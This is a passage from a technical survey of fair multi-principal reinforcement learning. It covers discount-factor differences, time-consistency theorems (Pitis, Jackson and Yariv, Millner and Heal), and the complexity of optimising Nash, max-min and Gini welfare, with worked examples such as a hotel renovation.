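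The sharp switch also depends on linear rewards. Suppose a principal's reward is the square root of its share, so that each extra bit of the good is worth less than the one before. Maximising the sum of normalised returns then gives the impatient principal 96% of the good at step 0, and 89%, 70%, 42%, 18% and 7% over the next five steps. This is the gradual handover that Gollier and Zeckhauser describe. The returns are 0.890 and 0.796, compared with 0.707 each for an equal split, so the trade still helps both principals, but by less than before. The more a principal dislikes fluctuations, the smaller the gain from shifting its share over time.

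With linear rewards, the three-step plan leaves the patient principal with nothing for three steps, and a floor could again remedy this. In one of Gollier and Zeckhauser's examples, each member gets a minimum level of subsistence and only the surplus changes hands. If each principal in the sharing model must get at least 0.2 units at every step, the agent can trade only the remaining 0.6, and the Nash plan still switches this surplus to the patient principal after three steps. The impatient principal's return is then 0.725 and the patient principal's is 0.637. Both are lower than without the floor but still well above the 0.5 from an equal split.

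## Theorems on principals with different discount factors

In the sharing model, the efficient plans serve the impatient principal first and the patient one afterwards. Bahmani and colleagues prove a similar result for any Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions. If the agent maximises the sum of the principals' raw returns, the best plan may begin with a compromise, but after a finite number of steps it follows the most patient principal's preferences.

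### When should the hotel invest?

Their main example is a hotel that earns its two owners, Alice and Bob, $3 million each per year. They can renovate it once. Renovation costs each of them $1 million and that year's income, and from the next year on each earns $6 million a year. Alice has a discount factor of 2/3 and Bob has one of 1/3. If they wait k years before investing, their returns in millions are:

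Alice: 9 + 2 × (2/3)ᵏ

Bob: 4.5 − 2.5 × (1/3)ᵏ

Alice wants to invest immediately, while Bob wants never to invest. They receive the same amount every year, so they disagree only because they differ in patience.

| Years before investing | Alice | Bob | Sum | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 2 | 13 | 4.69 |
| 1 | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14 | 6.16 |
| 2 | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 | 6.46 |
| 3 | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14 | 6.50 |
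| 4 | 9.40 | 4.47 | 13.86 | 6.48 |
| Never | 9 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 6.36 |

The sum is highest after a wait of two years. (The paper gives the maximum as 14.2, but its own formula yields 14.11.)

No stationary policy can carry out this plan, because the hotel is in the same state every year until the renovation. A stationary policy without randomness must renovate at once or never, which gives a sum of 13 or 13.5 respectively. Randomising raises the expected sum slightly, to 13.67 if the agent postpones the renovation with probability 3/4 each year, and to 13.68 at the best probability, about 0.81. This is still below the plan's 14.11, because a random date is often too early or too late.

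### Why counting steps is enough

Postponing the investment by two years gives the highest total return. Alice's preferred plan of investing at once gives returns of 11 and 2. Each one-year postponement lowers Alice's return by 2/3 and raises Bob's by 5/3, as measured in the year of the decision. Discounted to the start, a postponement in year j lowers Alice's return by (2/3) × (2/3)ʲ and raises Bob's by (5/3) × (1/3)ʲ. The total therefore rises by 1 in year 0 and by 0.11 in year 1, but falls by 0.11 in year 2. Later postponements also lower the total, because Bob's gain halves each year relative to Alice's loss.

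The algorithm of Bahmani and colleagues applies the same reasoning to any finite decision process:

1. Find the policy that is best for the most patient principal. If several are equally good, let the next most patient principal choose among them, and so on.
2. For each state and action, calculate what each principal would gain or lose if the agent took that action once and then returned to this policy. Multiply principal i's figure by γᵢʲ if the agent does so at step j.
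3. Find a step κ after which no such deviation raises the sum. Then work backwards from κ to step 0, choosing the best action for every state and step.

The step κ exists because the most patient principal's losses shrink more slowly than the other principals' gains. If a deviation leaves that principal indifferent, the same comparison applies to the next most patient.

The sum of returns under any policy equals the sum under the policy from the first step plus the expected net gains from all deviations. Each gain depends only on the state, the action and the number of steps taken. The agent therefore does not need to remember how it reached a state or to randomise, so a counting policy is enough.

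The most patient principal determines the policy only from the state that the earlier steps produced, which may have little value. Under max-min welfare on raw returns, for example, the patient principal in the sharing model gets every unit after about 15 steps, but its normalised return is only 0.2.

### Discount factors that are close together

The algorithm runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, provided that the discount factors are not too close together. For each pair of neighbouring factors γ > γ′, the quantity 1/(γ/γ′ − 1) must also grow no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. This quantity is 1.25 for the factors 0.9 and 0.5, and 899 for 0.9 and 0.899. The condition is mild in practice, because the quantity stays below 1,000 whenever a designer rounds the factors to three decimal places.

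Without it, κ can become very large. In one family of examples, the two discount factors are n/(2n − 1) and (n + 1)/(2n + 1). For n = 10 they are about 0.526 and 0.524, and the algorithm has to look 762 steps ahead. For n = 100 it has to look 120,324 steps ahead, although n is only one digit longer. The algorithm still finds the right answer, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of digits in n. These examples don't rule out a faster algorithm.

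Bahmani and colleagues also measured running times on 100 randomly generated processes with 30 states and two principals. The algorithm took about 0.3 seconds when the larger discount factor was 1.32 times the smaller and about 0.01 seconds when it was 16 times the smaller.

### Why the best stationary policy is hard to find

A designer might prefer a stationary policy for its simplicity, but finding a good one is harder. Bahmani and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether some stationary policy reaches a given sum of returns, so no known algorithm can decide this in polynomial time for every problem. The result holds even for two principals who always receive identical rewards.

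The proof translates the logic problem 3-SAT into a decision process. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "x or not-y or z". In the decision process, each literal (a variable or its negation) is a state with two actions. "Up" gives both principals a reward of −1 now and 1 at every later step, while "down" gives them 1 now and −1 at every later step.

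The run starts at a randomly chosen variable or clause. From a variable, the agent moves to the variable or its negation, arriving at step 2. From a clause, it moves to one of the clause's literals, arriving at step 3. With discount factors of 0.54 and 0.4, choosing "down" at step 2 adds about 0.003 to the sum of returns, and choosing "up" at step 3 adds about 0.006. The opposite choices subtract the same amounts. A policy that counts steps goes down at step 2 and up at step 3.

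A stationary policy has to treat a literal the same way at either step. To match the counting policy, it needs an "up" literal in every clause, and no variable and its negation can both be "up". Reading "up" as true then gives a solution to the puzzle. Forbidding the agent to count steps therefore turns an easy problem into a hard one, and the best stationary policy may still have a lower sum than the counting policy.

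### The hotel under other welfare functions

Bahmani and colleagues maximise only the sum, but the formulas for Alice's and Bob's returns also give the best waiting time under the other rules. Suppose the weight on Bob's raw return is ρ times the weight on Alice's. After k years, waiting one more year raises the weighted sum if

2.5ρ > 2ᵏ

With equal weights, ρ is 1 and the condition holds in years 0 and 1, so the best wait is two years. Normalising the returns doubles ρ, because 1 − 1/3 is twice 1 − 2/3, and this increases the best wait to three years.

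| Rule | Years before investing |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian, raw returns | 2 |
| Utilitarian, normalised returns | 3 |
| Nash, raw or normalised returns | 3 |
| Gini 5/9 and 4/9, raw returns | 2 |
| Gini 5/9 and 4/9, normalised returns | 3 |
| Gini 2/3 and 1/3, raw returns | 3 |
| Gini 2/3 and 1/3, normalised returns | 4 |
| Max-min, raw or normalised returns | never |
| Utilitarian, Gini or max-min at each step | 0 if δ is above 4/7, never if it is below |

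An agent that maximises max-min welfare never invests, because Bob is worse off than Alice under every plan. His raw return is at most 4.5 and hers is at least 9. After normalisation, his is at most 3 and hers is at least 3. The agent therefore maximises Bob's return alone, even though never investing gives him only 0.09 more than waiting three years would, and gives Alice 0.59 less.

Both owners receive the same amount each year, so average, Gini and max-min welfare at each step all equal that amount. The best plan then depends only on the designer's δ, and no value of δ makes a wait of two or three years the unique best plan. Step-by-step Nash welfare is undefined because the reward is negative in the year of the investment.

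### When the most patient principal governs in the end

The hotel also eventually follows Alice's preferred plan under Nash welfare, even though Nash welfare is not a weighted sum. This is because a policy that maximises a concave welfare function of expected returns also maximises some weighted sum of those returns.

The proof uses two convex sets. The first contains every list of expected returns that the agent can achieve, and it is convex because the agent can mix two policies by tossing a biased coin at the start. The second contains the lists that the welfare function ranks above the best achievable list. The sets don't overlap, so a flat surface separates them, and its slope gives a weight for each principal. The best achievable list has the highest weighted sum in the first set. Monotonicity ensures that no weight is negative.

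Under Nash welfare, each principal's weight is inversely proportional to their return. After a three-year wait, Alice's return is 9.59 and Bob's is 4.41, so Bob's weight is 2.18 times Alice's. With ρ = 2.18, the condition for delaying another year holds up to year 2 and fails in year 3, which confirms that waiting three years is best even if the agent may randomise.

The theorem of Bahmani and colleagues covers weighted sums, because one can multiply each principal's rewards by their weight. Under any concave welfare function, the agent therefore eventually follows the most patient principal with a positive weight. In the hotel, max-min welfare gives Alice a weight of zero, so the agent follows Bob for ever. In the sharing model, max-min welfare equalises the returns, both weights are positive, and the patient principal gets every unit from step 3 onwards.

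A small positive weight is enough, although it delays the handover. Even if Bob's weight were 1,000 times Alice's, the hotel would invest after 12 years. This argument applies to the welfare of expected returns. The theorem does not apply directly to expected welfare, because a principal's weight can then differ from run to run.

### An agent that keeps changing its plan

So far, the agent has made its plan at step 0 and kept to it. Problems arise if it replans at every step. Pitis shows this with an example in which the agent adds the raw returns from work (reward 0.3, discount factor 0.9) and play (reward 0.5, discount factor 0.5).

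| Plan | Sum of returns |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. But tomorrow it faces the same plans with the same values, so it plays again. It never starts work and ends up with 1.00, the lowest value in the table. Today, the agent values playing tomorrow at 0.25 and working tomorrow at 0.27. When tomorrow comes, it values them at 0.5 and 0.3, so its preference reverses.

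The hotel owners have the same problem. Every year, the sum of their returns is highest if they invest two years later, so they never invest. Their returns then sum to 13.5 instead of 14.11, and Bob gets his preferred outcome.

### Pitis's impossibility theorem

Pitis proves that no choice of weights solves this problem as long as the weights stay fixed. The theorem concerns preferences over prospects, where a prospect is a current state together with a policy for the future. Two of its four axioms, expected utility and Pareto indifference, are the premises of Harsanyi's theorem. The other two are:

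- Dynamic consistency. If two plans start with the same action, the agent ranks them today in the same way as it will rank what remains of them tomorrow.
- Technical conditions. The method works for any preferences the principals might have, and each principal's preferences can affect the result.

The principals' preferences are dynamically consistent, but their discount factors may differ. If there are at least three policies, none of which is a mixture of the other two, no preferences for the agent satisfy all four axioms.

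The proof compares two ways of discounting. By Harsanyi's theorem, the agent's value for a prospect is a weighted sum of the principals' values, w₁V₁ + w₂V₂, plus a constant. By expected utility and dynamic consistency, the agent's value today is a reward plus some discount factor γ times its value tomorrow. Now take two plans that start with the same action, and let D₁ and D₂ be the differences that the rest of the plan makes to each principal, measured tomorrow. The agent can calculate the difference between the plans today in two ways:

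- Discount each principal's difference first and then add: w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂.
- Add first and then discount: γ(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂).

The results must be equal for every pair of plans. If a pair matters only to the first principal, D₂ is zero and γ must equal γ₁, and likewise γ must equal γ₂ if a pair matters only to the second. Both conditions can hold only if the principals have the same discount factor. The proof needs three policies to construct such pairs, because mixing two of them in the right proportion gives one principal the same value as the third policy.

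The proof also assumes that preferences over the future don't depend on the past, so the weights w₁ and w₂ are the same today and tomorrow. Pitis argues that this is the assumption to give up.

### Letting the weights change

His remedy is to multiply each principal's weight by that principal's discount factor after every step. In the example, the weights start at 1 and become 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work after one step. Playing is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and working is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. These are the same values as when the agent made its plan, so it starts work.

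To apply this rule, the agent adds one number per principal to the state, which takes much less memory than storing the whole history. When the discount factors are constant, the step count contains the same information, which is why an agent using the counting policies of Bahmani and colleagues can stick to the best plan.

Pitis does not think an agent should always be this consistent, because the preferences at step 0 would then decide everything that follows. That is troubling if the people affected at step 1,000 are a later generation. He proposes two compromises.

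The first, N-step commitment, resets the weights to their original values every N steps. In the example, the agent then plays once every N steps. With N = 30, the sum of returns measured from step 0 is 3.19, close to the maximum of 3.20. The hotel invests after two years if N is at least 3, but never if N is 1 or 2, because the weights reset before the investment is due.

The other compromise, historical discounting, fades out old commitments gradually. After each step, the new weight is

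η × (old weight) × γᵢ/γ + (1 − η) × (original weight)

where γ is the discount factor chosen for the agent and η is between 0 and 1. At η = 1 the agent keeps to its original plan, and at η = 0 it starts afresh at every step. If γ is 0.9, the formula implies that the agent plays once and then works forever when η is above 0.9. When η is between 0.6 and 0.9 it plays for at least one more step before settling down to work, and when η is below 0.6 it plays forever.

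The advantage of historical discounting is clearer when preferences change. In a numerical example from Pitis, a preference for constant play changes over the first ten steps into a preference for playing once every ten steps. With η = 0.9, the agent plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every ten steps. Judged by the original preferences, this is worth 3.105 out of a possible 3.200. With η = 0, the agent plays for five steps before it settles into the new pattern, and the value is 2.635.

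The theorem does not determine the agent's own discount factor γ, and Pitis treats the choice as an ethical question that he does not answer. The choice does not affect an agent that follows its original plan, because changing γ rescales all the weights by the same factor. Under historical discounting, however, γ determines how the old weights compare with the original ones, so the thresholds of 0.6 and 0.9 hold only for γ = 0.9.

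### Replanning in the sharing model

Changing the weights over time is not enough to maximise Nash welfare. Suppose the agent in the sharing model maximises the Nash welfare of the principals' future returns at every step. At step 0, the best plan gives the impatient principal the first three steps. At step 1, the future looks the same as it did at step 0, so the best plan again gives the impatient principal the next three steps. The agent never reaches the patient principal's turn. The impatient principal gets a normalised return of 1 and the patient one gets 0, so the Nash welfare is 0, the lowest possible.

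The same happens under every other rule whose plan starts with the impatient principal, including the Gini rules on raw returns that favoured the patient principal. Under the sum of raw returns, the two principals are tied for the first unit. If the agent breaks the tie in favour of the impatient principal at every step, the sum falls from 10 to 2. Agents that replan in this way favour impatient principals because an impatient principal cares most about the next step, which is the only part of each plan that the agent carries out.

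To keep to the three-step plan, the agent needs two pieces of information about each principal. One is a running total of what the principal has received, discounted to step 0. The other is the original discount clock, γᵢᵗ, which shows how much the principal's future rewards count from the viewpoint of step 0. At step t, the agent maximises the Nash welfare of

(running total of principal i) + γᵢᵗ × (future return of principal i)

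This is the return over the whole run, so the agent is still maximising the same quantity as at step 0, and the rest of its plan is still optimal. At step 3, the impatient principal has received 0.875 and could gain at most 0.125 more. The patient principal has received nothing and could still get 0.729. The agent switches to the patient principal, as planned.

Under Nash welfare, the agent needs both the clocks and the past totals. If it keeps the clocks but ignores the totals, each principal's future return is multiplied by a constant, which never affects the choice. If it keeps the totals but values future rewards as though the run had just begun, the impatient principal always seems to have another 0.5 to gain from the next unit, while the patient principal seems to lose only a tenth of its future return, so the agent serves the impatient principal forever. For a sum of returns, the clocks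 alone are enough, because past totals add the same amount to every option.

N-step commitment has a drawback here too. If the agent makes a new Nash plan every ten steps, the impatient principal gets the first three steps of every ten. Measured from step 0, its return rises from 0.875 to 0.876, while the patient principal's falls from 0.729 to 0.584. The patient principal loses a lot for almost no gain to the impatient one, unless one thinks that the impatient principal at step 10 has a new claim.

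### Inconsistency with equal patience

Replanning can also go wrong when the principals share a discount factor. Cousins and colleagues give an example with max-min welfare. In the main state, the agent chooses at every step between rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 1). By symmetry, the best stationary policy picks each with probability 1/2. But a run may begin in a state that gives the first principal a head start of α and then leads to the main state.

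Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the head start is 1. The main state then begins at step 1, and the discounted rewards from that step on total 9. To equalise the two raw returns, the agent must favour the first principal with probability 4/9 and the second with probability 5/9, which gives each a return of 5. If the agent considers only future rewards once it reaches the main state, it goes back to probabilities of 1/2. The returns are then 5.5 and 4.5, so max-min welfare falls from 5 to 4.5.

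In ordinary reinforcement learning, one stationary policy is best from every starting state. The example shows that this isn't always true under max-min welfare, because whether an action in the main state is fair depends on how the agent got there, which isn't part of the state. If the head start is 9 or more, the agent should never favour the first principal again.

The failure is worse in the turn-taking model. If the agent uses no randomness, maximises the Nash welfare of future returns at every step, and breaks ties in favour of A, then every plan starts with A, so B never gets a turn.

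Unequal discount factors thus make even the sum of returns inconsistent, and non-linear welfare is inconsistent even when the discount factors are equal. With equal factors, the agent still needs running totals but not separate clocks, because it can divide every total by γᵗ.

### Jackson and Yariv on collective choice

Economists have studied a closely related problem, in which a group chooses a single stream of consumption for all its members. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) describes a household whose members, Constantine and Patience, have discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8. The sum of their discounted values is 20 for 10 units today and 19.5 for 15 units tomorrow, so they take the 10. If both options are a day further away, the sums are 13 and 13.35, so they prefer to wait for the 15. Economists call this pattern present bias. Jackson and Yariv prove that any weighted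 sum of returns is present-biased if at least two people with different discount factors have positive weight and everybody benefits equally from each amount of consumption.

The bias arises because the group's effective discount factor rises over time towards that of its most patient member. Jackson and Yariv note that this also holds for non-linear welfare functions, as long as their sensitivity to different members' returns is not too extreme. Max-min welfare in the hotel is an extreme case, since it does not depend on Alice's return at all.

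Their main theorem also covers rankings that aren't based on weighted sums. Suppose a group ranks streams of consumption by a smooth function, never ranks one stream above another if all its members prefer the other, and is time-consistent, meaning its rankings don't change when everything moves one step into the future. Then the group must use the discount factor of one of its members and ignore everyone who has a different one.

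One can see why a compromise discount factor fails with the factors 0.5 and 0.9. Change the common reward by +0.48 today, −1.4 at the next step and +1 at the step after that. At a discount factor of γ, this change is worth

0.48 − 1.4γ + γ² = (γ − 0.6)(γ − 0.8)

This change is worth 0.03 to both principals but −0.01 at a compromise factor of 0.7, so an agent that uses 0.7 would reject a change that both principals want. The impatient principal likes the gain today, and the patient one likes the gain two steps later. Jackson and Yariv's proof constructs such a change for any compromise factor. When the principals receive identical rewards, such changes are also an argument against step-by-step welfare with a δ between their discount factors.

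Majority voting doesn't avoid the problem. In another example from the paper, three voters have discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 1 and choose among three streams. One stream is constant for three steps, and the other two move some consumption from the middle step to the first and last. A majority prefers the second stream to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third, so voting gives no stable ranking.

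### Is consistency really impossible?

The theorem's definition of time consistency is stricter than the everyday meaning of keeping to a plan. Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, separate three properties:

- Stationarity: today's ranking of two streams stays the same if both start one step later.
- Time invariance: tomorrow's ranking of future streams is the same as today's.
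- Time consistency: a plan that is best today is still best tomorrow.

Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. Jackson and Yariv show that a group can't have stationary preferences unless it ignores some members, but they implicitly assume time invariance. A group that gives up time invariance can still be time-consistent. Millner and Heal prove that a weighted sum is time-consistent if and only if each person's weight is multiplied by that person's discount factor each period. Pitis later proposed this rule for artificial agents. Both impossibility theorems therefore rule out only those time-consistent agents whose preferences don't depend on the past.

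This distinction also affects how to interpret the evidence. Jackson and Yariv asked laboratory participants to choose streams of payments for other people, whose discount factors the experimenters set through exchange rates for coloured tokens. About three quarters of the participants showed a present bias, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent by the paper's definition. But the participants never faced the same decision again later. As Millner and Heal point out, the experiment is strong evidence against stationarity but provides little evidence about whether people keep to their plans. They cite a 2014 study of household spending by Adams and colleagues as evidence that some groups do. Its data fit a model with shrinking weights fairly well, but not one with a single discount factor and fixed weights.

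Whether an agent should keep to its plan depends partly on who its principals are. Millner and Heal imagine twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune at 60. A planner divides it equally. Ten years later, the impatient Ada has spent much more of her share than Bertha. A planner who considers only the future would take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada, who would spend those too. Most people would find this unfair. The sharing model has the same structure, because the impatient principal has already had its turn.

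The case is different when a country decides how fast to extract its oil and each generation has its own views about the future. Millner and Heal expect each generation to start afresh, though they offer this as a description, not an ideal. N-step commitment and historical discounting make most sense in this setting because they limit how long one generation's preferences can bind the next.

What the discount factors mean also matters. Suppose a factor of 0.5 is the probability that a customer stays for another step, and the agent can see who is still there. Multiplying the claim of a customer who is present at step 3 by 0.5³ would be a mistake, because that customer's current claim is as strong as anyone else's. The agent should instead add each customer's presence to the state and drop the discount clock, though it would still need the running totals if the welfare function is non-linear.

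## How hard each objective is to optimise

Bahmani and colleagues' algorithm finds the best plan for a sum of returns in polynomial time. For other welfare functions, difficulty depends mainly on where the agent applies them. Suppose first that all principals share one discount factor γ.

Step-by-step welfare is the easiest objective to optimise. The designer combines the rewards at each step into a single number, W(r₁, …, rₙ), so the agent faces an ordinary decision process with one reward and one discount factor δ. Any standard algorithm works, and some deterministic stationary policy is optimal. The other two objectives apply W after adding up rewards over time, so the Bellman equation, which most standard algorithms rely on, no longer holds.

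### Why the Bellman equation fails

The Bellman equation defines the value of a state as the best available sum of the reward now and the discounted value of the next state:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′, and the sum runs over all s′. The equation can omit past rewards because they add the same amount to every option.

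Under a non-linear welfare function, past rewards can change which option is best. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) gives an example with Nash welfare. One policy offers future returns of (1, 1) and another offers (10, 0). On future returns alone, the first is better, with a welfare of 1 against 0. But if the principals have already received (0, 10), the totals are (1, 11) and (10, 10), so the second is better, with a welfare of 10 against 3.32.

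Standard algorithms can fail when W replaces the sum. Cousins and colleagues show how, using the turn-taking model under max-min welfare. Policy iteration, one of these algorithms, calculates the current policy's returns and then looks for a better choice now, assuming that the current policy resumes at the next step.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the current policy always picks A. The returns from the next step on, discounted to today, are (9, 0). Picking A now gives a total of (10, 0) and picking B gives (9, 1), so B is better, and the new policy always picks B. The next round switches back to A for the same reason, and the algorithm alternates between the two policies forever. This happens because it chooses today's action to compensate for an unfair future, then repeats that action at every step.

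A short calculation shows when the swings die out. If the current policy picks B with probability p, the improved one picks it with probability p′, where

p′ − 1/2 = −(γ/(1 − γ)) × (p − 1/2)

as long as the result lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.4, each round reverses the imbalance and shrinks it by a third, so the algorithm approaches a fair coin. From γ = 0.5 upwards, the imbalance no longer shrinks.

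Another problem with expected welfare is that even the best stationary policy can be very poor. In an example from Fan and colleagues, one of n principals, chosen at random, first receives a reward of 1. The agent then reaches the same state whoever received it, and must give 1 to everyone except one principal of its choice. If it leaves out the principal who already has a reward, everyone ends up with 1 and Nash welfare is 1. Otherwise, somebody ends up with 0, so Nash welfare is 0.

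A stationary policy can't depend on who received the first reward, so it leaves out the right principal with probability 1/n. Its expected Nash welfare is therefore 1/n, or 0.1 with ten principals, while a policy with memory reaches 1. Letting the policy depend on the step number doesn't help, because the agent makes its only real choice at the same step in every run.

In the same example, the agent gains nothing from memory if the objective is the welfare of expected returns. If it chooses whom to leave out at random, each principal expects 1/n from the first reward and 1 − 1/n from the second. These add up to 1, so the Nash welfare is 1, the same as with memory. Siddique and colleagues proved that, with a common discount factor, some stationary policy is always optimal for this objective, although it may need to randomise and may depend on the starting state.

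### Welfare of expected returns as a concave programme

To find that policy, the agent can choose how often to visit each state and take each action there, instead of choosing actions directly. The occupancy measure d(s, a) is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with a visit at step t counting as γᵗ. Each principal's expected return is a linear function of these frequencies:

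E[Gᵢ] = Σ d(s, a) rᵢ(s, a)

where the sum runs over all states and actions. The frequencies must also be consistent with the environment. If p(s) is the probability of starting in state s, then for every s

Σₐ d(s, a) = p(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′)

where the second sum runs over all pairs (s′, a′). In words, the agent can be in a state only if it starts there or arrives from somewhere else. The planning problem is then:

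maximise W(Σ d(s, a) r₁(s, a), …, Σ d(s, a) rₙ(s, a))

over all non-negative d that satisfy these constraints. To turn a solution into a policy, the agent picks action a in state s with probability d(s, a) divided by the sum of d(s, ·).

The turn-taking model has one state, and the constraint is d(A) + d(B) = 10. Nash welfare is the square root of d(A) × d(B), which is highest when both are 5. The agent should therefore toss a fair coin at every step.

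The constraints are linear and the objective is concave, so every local maximum is also a global one. Cousins and colleagues show that standard solvers get within any fixed tolerance of the optimum in polynomial time if W is also Lipschitz, meaning that a change in the returns changes welfare by at most a fixed multiple of that change. Utilitarian, max-min and Gini welfare are all Lipschitz, but Nash welfare isn't. Moving from (10, 0) to (10, 0.001) raises Nash welfare from 0 to 0.1, a hundred times the change in the return, and this ratio grows without bound as the change shrinks. Mandal and Gan nevertheless show that an agent can efficiently compute the best policy for Nash welfare when a run has a fixed number of steps and no discounting.

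Max-min welfare is easier still to optimise, because the problem becomes a linear programme. The agent maximises a number v subject to the extra constraint that E[Gᵢ] ≥ v for every principal i.

Gini welfare also leads to a linear programme, because it is the lowest weighted sum over all ways of assigning the weights to the principals. Written out directly, this takes one constraint for each of the n! orderings of the principals, or 3,628,800 for ten of them. A standard reformulation avoids the list. Gini welfare is a weighted combination of the sums S₁, …, Sₙ, where Sₖ adds up the k lowest returns and has weight wₖ − wₖ₊₁ (taking wₙ₊₁ as 0). Each of these sums is itself the solution to a small problem:

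Sₖ = max over t of [ kt − Σ max(0, t − E[Gᵢ]) ]

For returns of 1, 5 and 9, the best t for k = 2 is 5, which gives 10 − 4 = 6, the sum of the two lowest returns. Each Sₖ needs one variable for t and n more for the shortfalls, so ten principals require 110 extra variables instead of millions of constraints.

### Expected Nash welfare is hard even to approximate

This approach fails for expected welfare, because the frequencies determine only the average returns, not how returns vary between runs. In another example from Peng and colleagues, a robot taxi in neighbourhood A has three time steps left. It can serve A three times, serve each neighbourhood once, or drive to B and serve it twice. The returns for A and B are then (3, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) respectively.

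Tossing a coin between the first and last options gives expected returns of (1.5, 1), which are better than (1, 1) under any welfare function that satisfies Pareto optimality. So no weighted sum ranks the balanced trip highest, but it is the only option with a positive expected Nash welfare, because each of the others leaves one neighbourhood with nothing.

Fan and colleagues prove that maximising expected Nash welfare is hard even when chance plays no role in the environment. They translate the problem of dividing indivisible goods into a decision process:

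1. Each of the m goods becomes a state, and the agent passes through these states in a fixed order.
2. In each state, the agent has n actions, one for each principal who could receive the good.
3. The recipient's reward is the value it puts on the good. Everyone else gets 0.

Without discounting, a principal's return is the total value of the goods it receives. With discounting, dividing each reward by its discount weight restores the original values. A random policy's expected welfare is an average over divisions, so it can't exceed the welfare of the best single division. Finding a good policy therefore amounts to finding a good division of the goods.

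Euiwoong Lee proved in 2017 that maximising the Nash welfare of such a division is APX-hard. This means that, unless P = NP, there is a constant factor within which no polynomial-time algorithm can always approximate the best division. The same therefore holds for expected Nash welfare. The result doesn't rule out an algorithm with a weaker guarantee, and Fan and colleagues leave open which factors are achievable.

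Finding the exact optimum is also hard for expected max-min and Gini welfare. If two principals agree that five goods are worth 5, 4, 3, 3 and 3, the best division gives one principal the first two goods and the other the rest, so each gets 9. Deciding whether such an equal split exists is the partition problem, which is NP-hard in general. Under the welfare of expected returns, the agent can toss a coin for each good, and both principals expect 9. Welfare of expected returns is much easier to optimise because averaging over runs makes the goods divisible.

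### Welfare Q-learning, step by step

Fan and colleagues propose an algorithm for expected welfare that gives up any guarantee of finding the optimum. It adapts Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table Q with an estimate of the future return for each state and action. In Welfare Q-learning, each entry is a list of n estimates, one per principal. After filling the table with arbitrary values (and zeros for states where a run ends), the agent proceeds as follows:

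1. At the start of a run, set the running total R to zero for every principal and the step count c to zero.
2. In state s, choose a random action with a small probability. Otherwise choose the action a that maximises W(R + γᶜ Q(s, a)).
3. Take the action, and observe the list of rewards r and the next state s′.
4. Find the action a* that maximises W(γ Q(s′, a)) in the next state.
5. Move the entry Q(s, a) part of the way towards r + γ Q(s′, a*). The learning rate sets how far.
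6. Add γᶜ r to R and 1 to c, then return to step 2 from state s′ unless the run is over.

Step 2 takes past rewards into account. The factor γᶜ discounts future rewards to the start of the run, as the running total is also discounted to that point. The entries have to be lists because the agent must add past and future rewards before applying W.

However, step 4 does not account for the past, so the table predicts what would happen if the agent chose later actions by their future welfare alone. In step 2, the agent chooses them differently.

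This mismatch can lead the agent to choose a worse outcome. Suppose the principals have received (0, 10), there is no discounting, and W is Nash welfare. The agent can stop and collect (2, 0), or continue to a state that offers a choice between (1, 1) and (10, 0). Of those two, (1, 1) has the higher welfare when only future rewards count, so the table's entry for continuing is (1, 1). The agent therefore compares a total of (2, 10) for stopping with (1, 11) for continuing. Their welfares are 4.47 and 3.32, so it stops. If it had continued, step 2 would have chosen (10, 0), for a total of (10, 10) and a welfare of 10. More training doesn't correct the error, because step 4 never uses the running total.

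Fan and colleagues state a theorem that the table converges for any welfare function W, but explain that the limit is not guaranteed to be optimal when W is non-linear. They interpret each entry's limit as the returns from taking that action and then following the table while ignoring the past.

Even the convergence proof has a gap. It relies on a lemma that a full round of expected updates brings any two tables closer together. This would imply that updating leaves exactly one table unchanged, but the turn-taking model has no such table. Let γ be 0.9, and suppose that A has the higher welfare in an unchanging table. Then the entry for A must be (10, 0) and the entry for B must be (0, 1) + 0.9 × (10, 0) = (9, 1). This gives B the higher welfare under both Nash and max-min, which contradicts the assumption. Assuming that B has the higher welfare leads to the same kind of contradiction. The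 lemma's proof wrongly treats the action with the highest welfare as the best for each principal separately.

The algorithm may still converge in this example, because small learning rates average out the swings. The updates balance when the entries are (5.5, 4.5) for A and (4.5, 5.5) for B, where the two actions tie. With that table, an agent that has served A once compares totals of (5.95, 4.05) and (5.05, 4.95), and serves B next. So the algorithm can work even where its proof fails, and it does well in Fan and colleagues' own simulations, but the theorem doesn't show that it converges in general.

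### A Bellman equation with memory

Peng and colleagues repair the Bellman equation by adding the running total R and the number of steps left, t, to the state. For a run of T steps, the value at the end is V(s, R, 0) = W(R), and before that it is

V(s, R, t) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′, R + γᵀ⁻ᵗ r(s, a), t − 1)

The reward is now added to the running total instead of appearing as a separate term, and the agent applies W only once, at the end of the run. In the example of choosing between stopping and continuing, continuing is worth 10 under this equation and stopping is worth 4.47, so the agent continues.

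The equation is exact, but discounted running totals can take an enormous number of values, so the algorithm, Reward-Aware Value Iteration, rounds each total down to a grid. Peng and colleagues assume that the state and action determine the reward, and that W is smooth enough for a small rounding error to have a small effect. Under these assumptions, they prove that a fine enough grid keeps the loss in expected welfare below any chosen ε.

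For their main example, the sum of ln(Gᵢ + 1), the running time is proportional to

|S|² |A| (n²T²/ε)ⁿ

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The time is polynomial in the size of the environment but exponential in the number of principals, so the result is compatible with the hardness theorem. With 100 steps and ε = 0.1, the formula calls for a grid of about 1.6 × 10¹¹ running totals for two principals and 10³² for five. Peng and colleagues use much coarser grids in their experiments, so the guarantee doesn't cover those runs.

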